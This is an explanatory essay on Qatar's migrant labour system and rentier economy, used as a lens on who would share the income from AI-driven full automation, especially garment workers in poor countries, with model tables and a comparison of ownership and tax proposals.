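Not everyone with roots in Qatar can claim the benefits. A child with a Qatari mother and a foreign father does not inherit her citizenship. Since 1996 the government has also stripped members of one clan, the Ghufran, of their citizenship. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* describes how some became stateless and lost access to state jobs, subsidies, schools and health care. A Qatari's share of the gas revenue therefore depends on citizenship, which the government can withdraw.

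### How the sponsorship system tied migrants to employers

The Gulf states admit foreign workers through a sponsorship system called kafala. Each worker needs a sponsor, usually the employer, and the worker's work and residence permits depend on that sponsor, as Amnesty International Norge's *Qatar* describes. Until Qatar changed its rules, workers there also needed their employer's consent to change jobs and, for many years, to leave the country. Workers who walked out on their employer lost the right to be in Qatar and could be arrested for "absconding".

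In the bargaining model, sponsorship lowers a worker's outside option by law. Suppose a Nepali builder's work is worth 600 dollars a month to his employer, and his wage is what he could earn elsewhere plus a fifth of the gap between that and 600 dollars. If his only alternative is to go home and earn 150 dollars, his wage is 240 dollars. If another firm in Doha could hire him for 400, his wage would be 440. The difference of 200 dollars a month comes entirely from the rule against changing jobs.

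Debt makes it harder for workers to go home. *Qatar provides little improvement for World Cup workers, report finds*, an article in The National, summarises Human Rights Watch research which found that workers paid between 700 and 2,600 dollars to get jobs in Qatar. That is two and a half to nine and a half months' pay at today's minimum wage, and many borrow it from informal lenders. An employer who pays late or keeps a worker's passport relies on the same fear of losing money that kept dispatch workers at Foxconn, but he also has the support of the police.

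Purchasing practices cause some of the late pay, much as they do in garment factories. Human Rights Watch's *Qatar* (2025) reviewed the contracts and emails of two subcontractors, one of which had supplied thousands of workers to government agencies and large builders. Both struggled to pay wages when clients did not pay them, and one had threatened legal action without result. The Qatari state, which regulates wages, therefore sometimes delays them by paying late as a customer.

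### What changed around the World Cup

FIFA awarded Qatar the 2022 men's World Cup in 2010, and the construction that followed drew foreign attention to the country's migrant workers. From 2018 to the end of 2023, the ILO ran a programme with the government that produced new complaints procedures, a minimum wage and an electronic system that checks whether employers have paid their workers. According to Human Rights Watch's *Qatar* (2020), the government announced in October 2019 that workers would be able to change jobs and leave the country without their employer's consent, and it changed the law the following year.

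Some observers thought these reforms were substantial. Chandra (2021), in *The World Cup and Politics of the Pandemic in Qatar*, called them the unfinished result of two decades of liberalisation. They removed the most important parts of sponsorship on paper and went further than most neighbouring countries' reforms.

Enforcement has been much weaker. According to Human Rights Watch's report on 2025, workers who want to change jobs still need a signed letter from their employer in practice. "Absconding" is still a crime, even for people escaping abuse, and employers who confiscate passports or charge illegal fees usually go unpunished. The minimum wage has stayed at 1,000 riyals (about 275 dollars) a month since 2021, and the minimum pension for a citizen is 15 times as much. Amnesty International says that domestic workers, mostly women, remain outside the labour law and continue to report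 beatings and sexual assault.

The number of migrants who died is disputed. The Guardian reported in 2021 that more than 6,500 people from five South Asian countries had died in Qatar since 2010. That total covers all causes and occupations, so it does not show how many died building for the World Cup. Qatari authorities attribute most migrant deaths to natural causes, rarely investigate them, and have not published the data on victims' ages and jobs that would settle the question. In November 2024 FIFA announced a $50 million legacy fund that included no money for compensation, according to Inside World Football's *HRW report warns that kafala labour system is alive and killing*.

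The war between the United States, Israel and Iran reached the Gulf in early 2026 and tested how well the reforms protected workers in a crisis. Human Rights Watch interviewed 38 migrants across six Gulf states that March. In its *Gulf Countries* (2026), a delivery worker in Qatar says he was afraid of missiles each time he went out, but thought only about "how to make the next 10 riyals". His contract required 12 hours a day and at least ten orders. Other workers in the region were on unpaid leave and still had recruitment loans to repay.

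In Human Rights Watch's *Gulf States* (2026), written with Amnesty International, migrants in several countries report that police checked their phones for pictures of attacks. One in Qatar said even talking to the researcher was frightening. Interviews with small groups cannot show how common abuse is, and fear of arrest probably keeps the worst-treated people from taking part. Migrants in Qatar still cannot form independent unions. *Qatar's labour reforms highlighted at Doha Dialogue* (The Peninsula, 2026) reports that the government presented its reforms as a model at a labour conference in Tanzania in October.

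### Why a government that lives on gas needs its people less

Political scientists call countries like Qatar rentier states because their governments get most of their income as rent from a resource that foreigners buy. In theory, workers have more leverage over a government that depends on taxing their wages. Suppose a government raises 80 of every 100 dollars it spends from wage taxes. A general strike that halves wages costs it 40 dollars, so it has to bargain. A government that raises 5 dollars from wages and 95 from gas loses only 2.50, as long as gas exports continue.

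The need for taxes also gives rulers a reason to build schools, courts and roads, since richer people pay more tax. A government with gas revenue can do without a productive population, and it can buy consent with jobs and subsidies. Citizens who pay no tax may in turn expect less say in how the government spends its money than taxpayers who vote on it.

Qatar fits this description fairly well. It held its first national legislative council election in 2021, and in November 2024 voters approved the emir's proposal in a referendum to go back to appointing all the members. Criticising the emir is a crime.

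*The Intelligence Curse* applies the theory to AI, arguing that governments that get their revenue from AI companies would lose the incentive to invest in people, as many oil states have. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that governments need citizens to staff the police, the army and the courts, and that AI could take over this work too. On this view, rich democracies might start to resemble rentier states, and the citizens whom Barnett and colleagues expect to benefit would lose some of the power that won them their benefits.

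### Norway, Equatorial Guinea and Oman

Norway is the usual counterexample. Oil companies found its first large field in 1969, and the state took most of the profits through taxes and its own stakes. Since the 1990s it has put the surplus into a fund that invests abroad, and governments are meant to spend only the fund's expected return, now set at 3 per cent a year. In April 2025 the fund was worth over 1.7 trillion dollars, or more than 300,000 dollars per person. Three per cent of that is about 9,000 dollars a year, which people receive through public services and pensions.

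In Equatorial Guinea, a small country in central Africa, the government earned just over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. President Teodoro Obiang's circle kept most of it. Deaths of young children fell from 263 per thousand births in 1971 to 109 in 2010, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

Norway was already a stable democracy with competent officials and little corruption when it found oil, so its success may owe more to its institutions than to how it used the money. Research by Masi and Ricciuti, which *The Intelligence Curse* cites, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that established democracies did not.

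Researchers still disagree about whether oil itself helps authoritarian governments stay in power. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews hundreds of studies and concludes that petroleum tends to keep such governments in power for longer. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no such effect. They object that comparing, say, Qatar with Denmark confuses the effect of oil with the effects of everything else that differs between the two countries. Qatar's ruling family was in power before the country exported any oil, so oil did not create the monarchy, though it may have helped the family stay in power.

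Oman complicates both sides' accounts. It earned about as much per person from resources as Equatorial Guinea, and one autocrat, Sultan Qaboos, ruled it for decades. Yet child deaths there fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. Oman's government was fighting a left-wing rebellion when its oil money arrived, and it built clinics and schools to win people over. Eibl and Hertog also tested this explanation across many countries, comparing oil states that faced subversion with similar states that did not, and found the same pattern.

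*The Intelligence Curse* replies that rulers can withdraw concessions once the threat has passed, and that surveillance and armed drones could make revolts hopeless. The claim about surveillance and drones is speculative, but there is good evidence that rulers generally share wealth when they have to. Oil wealth reached ordinary people where they could vote out a government or seriously threaten it. A garment worker in Dhaka has no such power over a government in Oslo or Washington.

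Norway is also an incomplete test of full automation. Oil has provided only about 30 per cent of state revenue, so the government has always depended on its people's work for much of the rest. No democracy has yet had to share wealth that its citizens played almost no part in producing.

### What happened when the gas stopped

An Iranian attack damaged Qatar's main gas export plant early in the war, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped. Qatar exported 18 cargoes of liquefied gas in six months, down from 509 in the same period a year earlier (Lakshmi, 2026, *Iran War's Biggest Economic Casualty?*). Government revenue fell by 42 per cent in the first half of 2026 (Nagraj and Mostafa, 2026, *Qatar's government revenue fell 42% in first half due to Iran war*). The damaged gas plants may not all restart until mid-2029 (Cabral, 2026, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back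 online ahead of schedule*).

Qatar's citizens have had large public savings to fall back on. Sergie (2026) reports in *Iran war blows hole in Qatar budget* that the government's deficit in the second quarter was 5.8 billion dollars. The government's investment fund holds about 500 billion, enough to cover deficits of that size for more than 20 years. The government still cut departments' budgets by up to 30 per cent. It also cut overseas aid by nearly 85 per cent, and the foreigners who had been receiving the money had no way to object.

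A country that lived on the output of machines could face a similar shock if a war, a blockade or a foreign supplier cut off its chips or energy. If its income was ample, its citizens might barely notice. People abroad who depended on its voluntary transfers would probably notice first.

### Robots in the migrants' place

If robots did the work of Qatar's migrants, most of the abuses that Human Rights Watch and Amnesty report would end. Nobody would owe a recruiter 2,600 dollars, collapse in the heat on a building site or wait months for wages. The state would have little reason to keep the sponsorship system, since its main purpose is to supply and control labour. Some of the migrants are in forced labour, and the case for automation is strongest for them.

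But about 2.1 million foreign workers would lose their jobs, and most would have to go home. Many support families there, and money from workers abroad makes up more than a fifth of Nepal's national income. The migrants' only claim on Qatar is to their wages, so it would end with their jobs. Even long service may not protect migrants. Some 400,000 Palestinians had staffed much of Kuwait's economy for decades, but nearly all of them fled or had to leave around the Gulf War of 1990–91, and Kuwait recruited other foreigners in their place.

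Barnett and colleagues could reply that robots would make everyone so rich that sharing would cost little, but Qatar's experience is not encouraging. Its investment fund amounts to about $1.7 million for each of its roughly 290,000 citizens, but only $156,000 each if everyone living there had an equal share. *Sharing citizenship* reports survey experiments that asked Qataris which immigrants they would accept as fellow citizens. They were willing to share with a narrow group of similar ethnic origin, and an applicant's other qualities mattered less. Qataris are not unusually selfish in this, since any closed group that divides a fixed income has the same reason to stay small.

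Norway is more generous, since most of its benefits go to legal residents, including immigrants, but it still excludes people abroad. Jennifer Gordon, a law professor at Fordham University, points out in *UBI and Immigrants* that almost all proposals for a basic income do too. She warns that a rich democracy might come to look like a Gulf state if its citizens could live on a basic income while foreigners without one took the remaining hard jobs. This danger is greatest under partial automation, when there are still unpleasant jobs to fill.

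Full automation would leave no jobs to import people for, and Barnett and colleagues' comparison would be closest to the truth for citizens of countries that owned or could tax the machines. But the comparison puts all of humanity in the position of Qatar's citizens, although Qatar has both citizens and migrants. Today's factory workers abroad would be even further from the citizens' position than the migrants are, since the migrants at least work in the country, can strike, and have drawn the attention of the ILO and FIFA. The factory workers would receive a share only if governments agreed to pay across borders, through something like the funds and dividends that some economists propose.

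## Who would own the machines, and who would share in their output

Factory workers abroad have no claim on anyone's machines comparable to a Qatari citizen's claim on gas revenue, but Barnett and colleagues expect the wealth from full automation to reach most people. Most families already own something, such as a house or a retirement account, and Barnett and colleagues think even a small holding would pay for a comfortable life in a far richer world. People who own nothing could rely on the state. Rich countries have spent a growing share of their income on social programmes, and wealthy taxpayers have not been able to stop this. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American output and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over 150,000 dollars a year.

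They admit that people who own almost nothing might "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". They call that risk small, but only for citizens of high-income democracies, which leaves out garment workers in Dhaka and phone assemblers in Zhengzhou.

Suppose that full automation multiplies the value of every company by ten, and that shares then pay 4 per cent a year. An American with 100,000 dollars of shares in a pension fund would have a million, which would pay 40,000 a year. A sewing worker in Dhaka who had put 500 dollars, nearly four months of the new minimum wage, into the same shares would receive 200 dollars a year. But few garment workers own any shares. Any savings they have are more likely to be a bank deposit, some jewellery or a plot in the village, and only the plot has much chance of rising in value as a result of automation.

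### What poor countries would lose

*We may miss the sweatshops*, a 2026 essay in the American magazine The Argument, is about the people this optimism leaves out. Britain grew rich on textiles, and almost every country that industrialised later started with them too, because the work needs many hands and fairly simple machines. Japan, South Korea and China each developed faster than the one before, since latecomers could import machinery and know-how and sell to customers who were already rich. Those customers bought from them only because cheap labour saved money, so cheaper robots would take the whole market.

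Workers could also lose the chance to move to richer countries. The strongest argument for admitting migrants is that the economy needs their labour. Without that need, a migrant who requires support would only cost voters money, and The Argument predicts that rich countries will tighten their borders just as poor ones lose their exports. Poor countries could still sell minerals, but if machines did the mining, the money would go to whoever controlled the recognised government, so a successful coup would be very lucrative.

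The essay also finds little precedent for large, lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones. The nearest exception is probably the European Union, whose richer members have financed roads, farms and training in poorer ones for decades. In some years these transfers have added several per cent to a recipient's national income. Unlike poor countries outside the EU, however, the recipients are members and vote on the budget.

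The Argument offers some grounds for hope. Cheap AI could improve schools, clinics and planning in poor countries, and local firms could use it to produce for local customers. But a country has to export something before it can import robots, and Bangladesh has mostly exported clothes.

### How progress can make a poor country poorer

Two economists, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, work out when a new technology harms a whole country. In the simplest version of their model, the world makes everything from capital and labour:

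output per worker = k^a

In a simple model, owners of capital receive a share of output and workers get the rest. A poor country has only workers, who make labour-intensive goods for export, such as clothes. An invention that lets machines take over some of their tasks raises the share that goes to owners of capital.

In a hypothetical case, the world has three units of capital per worker and an invention raises a from 0.4 to 0.5. Output per worker before the invention is set at 100 in the table.

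| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 100 | 112 | +12% |
| Wage | 60 | 56 | −7% |
| Income from capital, per worker | 40 | 56 | +40% |

In this scenario, the world is 12 per cent richer, but a country that lives entirely on its labour is 7 per cent poorer. Its terms of trade have worsened, so each shirt it exports buys less grain or medicine. To break even, it would need to own capital per worker equal to a little over a quarter of the world average. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that in a country that imports its food and already lives close to subsistence, the loss could push workers below it.

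Wages would rise in this example if the world had more than about six units of capital per worker, because the extra output would then outweigh the lost tasks. Machines now earn higher returns, so investors will build more of them and may eventually reach that level. But machines also need land, minerals and energy. If those are scarce enough, the owners of these resources can take the whole gain and workers can lose permanently, much as in Barnett's model of wages.

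AI markets also tend towards monopoly. A program costs a great deal to develop and almost nothing to copy, so one company can serve the whole world, and its users' data helps it stay ahead. Korinek and Stiglitz fear that a few "superstar countries" will collect most of the profits. Earlier technologies relied more on publicly financed research, which poor countries could use freely, whereas private companies hold much of the knowledge about AI. Companies that publish their models for anyone to download reduce this concentration of profits and knowledge, but they can stop publishing.

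A government can tax the winners from automation within its borders and compensate the losers, but no institution can do this between countries. Immigration restrictions may even encourage the automation that causes the losses. Korinek and Stiglitz cite the economist Lant Pritchett's point that rich countries keep their own wages high by keeping foreign workers out, which gives their inventors more reason to replace low-skilled labour than the world as a whole has.

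### What a simulation found, region by region

Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2021) estimated these effects in *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation*. Their model divides the world into 17 regions, each with a government, high-, middle- and low-skilled workers, and firms that adopt more automated methods when this is profitable. Capital can move between regions but workers cannot. Automation technology advances until 2050 at the pace implied by American data since 1980.

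| Region | Output in 2050 without automation, trillion dollars | With automation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 39.3 | 44.3 | +12.7% |
| United States | 45.3 | 47.7 | +5.1% |
| China | 72.7 | 75.3 | +3.6% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 10.8 | 10.5 | −2.4% |
| India | 31.7 | 30.8 | −2.9% |
| Mexico | 6.6 | 6.4 | −3.6% |
| World | 329.5 | 340.6 | +3.4% |

Firms in regions with cheap labour and little capital adopt the new methods late or never, because they gain nothing from them. A sewing robot is not yet profitable in Dhaka for the same reason. Investors move their money to the regions that do automate, and Mexico ends up with 9.2 per cent less capital than it would otherwise have had. Of all workers alive in 2050, 71.5 per cent are worse off than they would have been without automation, although more than nine in ten of the highly skilled are better off.

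In the full regional results, the winning regions gain a total of about 14.7 trillion dollars in 2050 and the losing regions lose about 3.5 trillion. The winners could therefore cover the losses with roughly a quarter of their gains, or 1.6 per cent of their output. That 1.6 per cent is about five times the share of national income that rich donor countries gave in aid in 2024.

Benzell and colleagues tested two policies. The first, a basic income for Americans, costs up to 5.1 per cent of American output and is funded mostly by taxes on the better paid. It leaves low-skilled Americans no worse off than without automation and takes about half of highly skilled Americans' gain from it. The second forces Indian firms to automate from 2067. India's output rises slightly. But even with the machines in India, young low-skilled Indians have no claim on the income from them and lose 11 to 20 per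 cent of their lifetime welfare, while the highly skilled gain 10 to 20 per cent.

The simulation covers modest, partial automation, in which American workers still receive 63 per cent of income in 2050. If automation proceeds ten times faster, American output is more than double what it would be without automation. Full automation would go further, so these results are a better guide to the coming decades than to the full automation advocates describe.

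### Whether people can bargain once nobody needs their work

Compensation looks affordable, so the dispute is mostly about whether anyone could make those who gain from automation pay it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues list ways ordinary people now influence the economy. They strike, choose whom to work for, and spend their wages with some companies while boycotting others. If AI did the work, all of these would weaken together, and the companies that profited would have more money to influence the governments that might tax them.

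Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich through dividends or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people cannot meet their basic needs even as the economy booms. A laid-off garment worker who receives no dividends and whose government has little money starts much closer to the second outcome.

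In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine also apply their reasoning about oil states to companies. They argue that Silicon Valley companies give engineers free meals and do their laundry because engineers are hard to replace, and would have no reason to if AI could do the work. Even if parents always want a human teacher, they argue, that is not enough if nobody has a reason to fund the school. They also think that a state that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind rivals that did not.

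Barnett and colleagues can point out that rich countries already spend heavily on pensioners, who cannot strike, as well as on the disabled and the parents of small children. In the American South, landowners seem to have stopped blocking federal welfare once they no longer needed cotton pickers, which suggests that workers can sometimes benefit from no longer being needed. But pensioners vote, they paid taxes while they worked, and younger taxpayers expect to grow old themselves. None of this applies to foreign workers who used to make clothes for those taxpayers.

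In *Technocalvinism*, Drago uses Barnett's earlier writing against the redistribution claim. Barnett had warned that people might one day lose their wealth "through expropriation or through violent revolution", and that they could not then live comfortably on wages alone. In another essay he had argued that people are largely selfish, so a good society has to reward useful behaviour and cannot count on generosity. Drago thinks the future Mechanize describes would depend on generosity, because the people receiving the money would have nothing to offer in return. Both writers have a commercial interest, since Drago co-founded a company that builds AI for individual users and Barnett co-founded Mechanize.

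*How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026) offers a more hopeful answer. Machines took over nearly all farm work in the United States, yet workers still receive about two thirds of national income. Corn costs about ten cents a pound at the farm, but corn chips cost 20 to 40 times as much per pound, because people still drive the trucks and stock the shelves. As machines get better at some tasks, those tasks get cheaper, and more of our spending goes to the tasks that still need people.

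The weakness of this reply for garment workers is that the jobs left after robots sew the shirts are in shops, hospitals and restaurants near the customers. A woman in Dhaka can take one only if the customers' country lets her in, and The Argument gives good reasons to doubt that it would. Poor countries have such jobs too, but the pay depends on what local people can spend.

AI Frontiers accepts that under full automation the owners of the machines would capture nearly all the income and that politics would decide the rest. It cites England in 1830, where farm labourers rioted against threshing machines and frightened the landowners. Two years later Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which gave the vote to much of the middle class but not to the labourers. Courts hanged 19 of the rioters and transported about 500 to Australia, and most farm workers got the vote only in 1884. Unlike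 those labourers, many workers in global supply chains would live in a different country from the machines' owners, which could make it harder for them to win a share of the income through politics.

The commentary also suggests that an hour's work might buy more than it does now, even at a tiny wage, because machines would make goods so cheap. This depends on whether food, housing and energy get cheaper as well as manufactured goods like shirts. Barnett's model assumes that land and energy stay scarce.

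### Six arrangements compared

Who would benefit depends on who owns the robots, software, energy and plant that would do the work, and on who can tax them.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who receives the money | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private shareholders | Directors and large investors | Owners of shares | Property law in the company's home country |
| Public fund | Government or parliament | Citizens or residents | That country's courts and voters |
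| Worker or common ownership | Members, or the state for them | Members or citizens | Co-operative rules, national law |
| Locally owned machines | Local firms and their lenders | Local owners, and customers through lower prices | Local law, and contracts with foreign software suppliers |
| Tax on automated output | The government that levies it | Whomever that government chooses | Audits, if trading partners tolerate the tax |
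| Dividend across borders | Governments, by treaty | Every adult in the countries covered | The continued consent of the states that pay |

Private ownership already exists, so it needs no new agreement. Under it, a garment worker receives part of the profits of the Chinese and American companies that develop sewing robots only if she buys shares or a fund buys them for her.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that companies that accept government help, or build on government-funded research, give some of their shares to a fund owned by everyone in the country. The American government did something similar in 2025 by taking about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for subsidies, although the Commerce Department holds the shares and they pay citizens nothing directly. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, while Norway's fund pays for public services.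 Alaskans' right to the dividend is weaker than many of them assumed. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's highest court ruled that politicians could set the amount.

A poor country could build such a fund before its factories closed. If Bangladesh put 1 per cent of its 39 billion dollars of annual garment exports into foreign shares for 20 years, and they returned 7 per cent a year, the fund would hold about 16 billion dollars, or 4,000 for each garment worker. Paying out 4 per cent a year would give each worker 160 dollars annually. If automation then multiplied share prices by ten, the annual payment would be 1,600 dollars, close to a year's pay at the new minimum wage. One per cent of sales is a large part of a factory's margin, so buyers would probably have to cover the contribution through higher prices. Still, this is the only arrangement in the table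 that gives garment workers a claim on foreign machines without a foreign government's agreement.

Supporters of common ownership want the public to run the machines as well as receive the income. Jacobin's *We Need to Move Beyond Robot Doomerism* (2026) imagines states and worker-owned enterprises using automation for public ends, and Bastani's programme is similar. But worker ownership can exclude some workers. The Mondragon group in Spain, the best-known federation of worker co-operatives, has owned factories abroad whose employees were not members. Full automation would make this problem worse, because a co-operative that admits people when they start work would admit nobody new. State ownership would solve this for citizens but exclude everyone else, so people in a poor country would be included only if their own state owned the machines and the machines were located there.

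Drago supports a different form of local ownership. He wants cheap models that small groups can run on their own computers, AI that works for one person's benefit, and new ways for small businesses to borrow. But a machine that everyone can buy earns its owner little. Suppose the price of a sewing robot fell to 6,400 dollars, at which it would pay for itself in two years in Bangladesh. Rival owners would then cut their prices until each robot earned only a normal return. If that return were 10 per cent, each robot would earn 640 dollars a year, or 53 a month, about two fifths of the minimum wage. Local customers would get cheaper clothes, and the larger profits would stay with whoever controlled something scarce, such as the software or the brand.

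Korinek and Stiglitz propose weakening technology owners' control by letting poor countries use inventions free of charge before the patents expire elsewhere. Inventors would lose little because they make most of their money in rich countries. Trade rules already let governments override some patents, but rich countries have often pressed them not to. Patent reform also would not help with software that a company keeps secret.

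### Taxing the output

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax that poor countries could collect themselves. AI companies bill for text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. The customer's country would add a surcharge to token sales. At 10 per cent, the company would owe ten cents on each dollar of tokens sold there. A tax on profits is easier to avoid, because a company can record its profits in a low-tax country.

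The cloud firms that run the models would keep an independent count to stop companies under-reporting. If that count proved unreliable, the government would charge a standard tax based on average use. As a last resort, inspectors would examine the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two checks need methods nobody has yet developed. A company could also escape the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers.

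The proposal has a more basic gap for factory workers, because the tax would apply only to final customers, to avoid discouraging investment. A factory that bought software for its robots would pay nothing, and Bangladesh would be taxing its own people's use of AI. If they spent 500 million dollars a year on it, a 10 per cent tax would raise 50 million, or 12.50 dollars a year for each garment worker, and AI companies might pass the cost on to their Bangladeshi customers. Taxing robot-made shirts where people buy them would raise far more, but the money would go to countries like Germany.

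Korinek and Stiglitz prefer to split each multinational's worldwide profit between countries by a formula, but warn that one based only on sales could disadvantage poor countries. American states have traditionally counted property and payroll as well as sales. A fully automated company has no payroll, so a poor country with few customers and no machines would get almost nothing under either formula.

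Any such tax would also have to withstand objections from the countries where the companies are based. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The same month, the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of a global minimum tax. Irwin and colleagues think a coalition could resist better than one country, and cite the privacy law that the European Union passed despite American opposition. Bangladesh sells most of its clothes to the United States and Europe, so it would be one of the easier members of a coalition to threaten.

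### One pool of profit, divided two ways

Korinek and Stiglitz remark that a truly universal basic income would cover all the citizens of the world. With Barnett and colleagues' tenfold growth, American output would rise from about 32 trillion dollars a year to 320 trillion. If half of this were profit from automated production and the government took a quarter of the profit, it would have 40 trillion dollars a year to hand out.

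| Who shares the 40 trillion | Adults | Each adult, per year | Each adult, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 270 million | 148,000 dollars | 12,300 dollars |
| Everyone in the world | 5.9 billion | 6,800 dollars | 565 dollars |

The first row is close to Barnett and colleagues' own figure. An equal share for everyone would be less than a twentieth of that, but it would still be about four times the new minimum wage in Bangladesh, and a former sewing worker would receive it without having to work.

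Many divisions in between are possible. The United States could use 23 per cent of the pool to pay every adult abroad the Bangladeshi minimum wage and still have about 114,000 dollars a year for each American adult. This would take 2.9 per cent of American output, about 13 times the share of national income that the country gave in aid in 2024, before the Trump administration closed its main aid agency. The result also depends heavily on how much output grows. If output only doubled, the same rules would give everyone in the world about 113 dollars a month, less than the Bangladeshi minimum wage.

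Delivering the money would be easier than guaranteeing that it continues. In western Kenya, the American charity GiveDirectly has been sending thousands of adults about 22 dollars a month by mobile phone under a 12-year commitment. Donors fund the payments voluntarily. A government's promise would last only until a later government changed its mind or needed the money, as Qatar needed its aid budget when the gas stopped.

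A treaty could instead transfer shares in the automated companies to an international fund, so that the fund would not have to ask for money every year. But a company's home country can tax it, nationalise it or freeze foreigners' holdings. In 2022 Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of Russia's central bank reserves. They had a strong reason, but a small country's shares would be no better protected than those reserves were.

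Korinek and Stiglitz think rich countries have a selfish reason to share, because people in poor countries might otherwise turn against globalisation. That threat is real while rich countries need what poor ones sell, but full automation would weaken it more for some countries than for others. Congo could still withhold its cobalt as long as batteries used it, whereas Bangladesh mostly sells sewing labour, which machines would replace.
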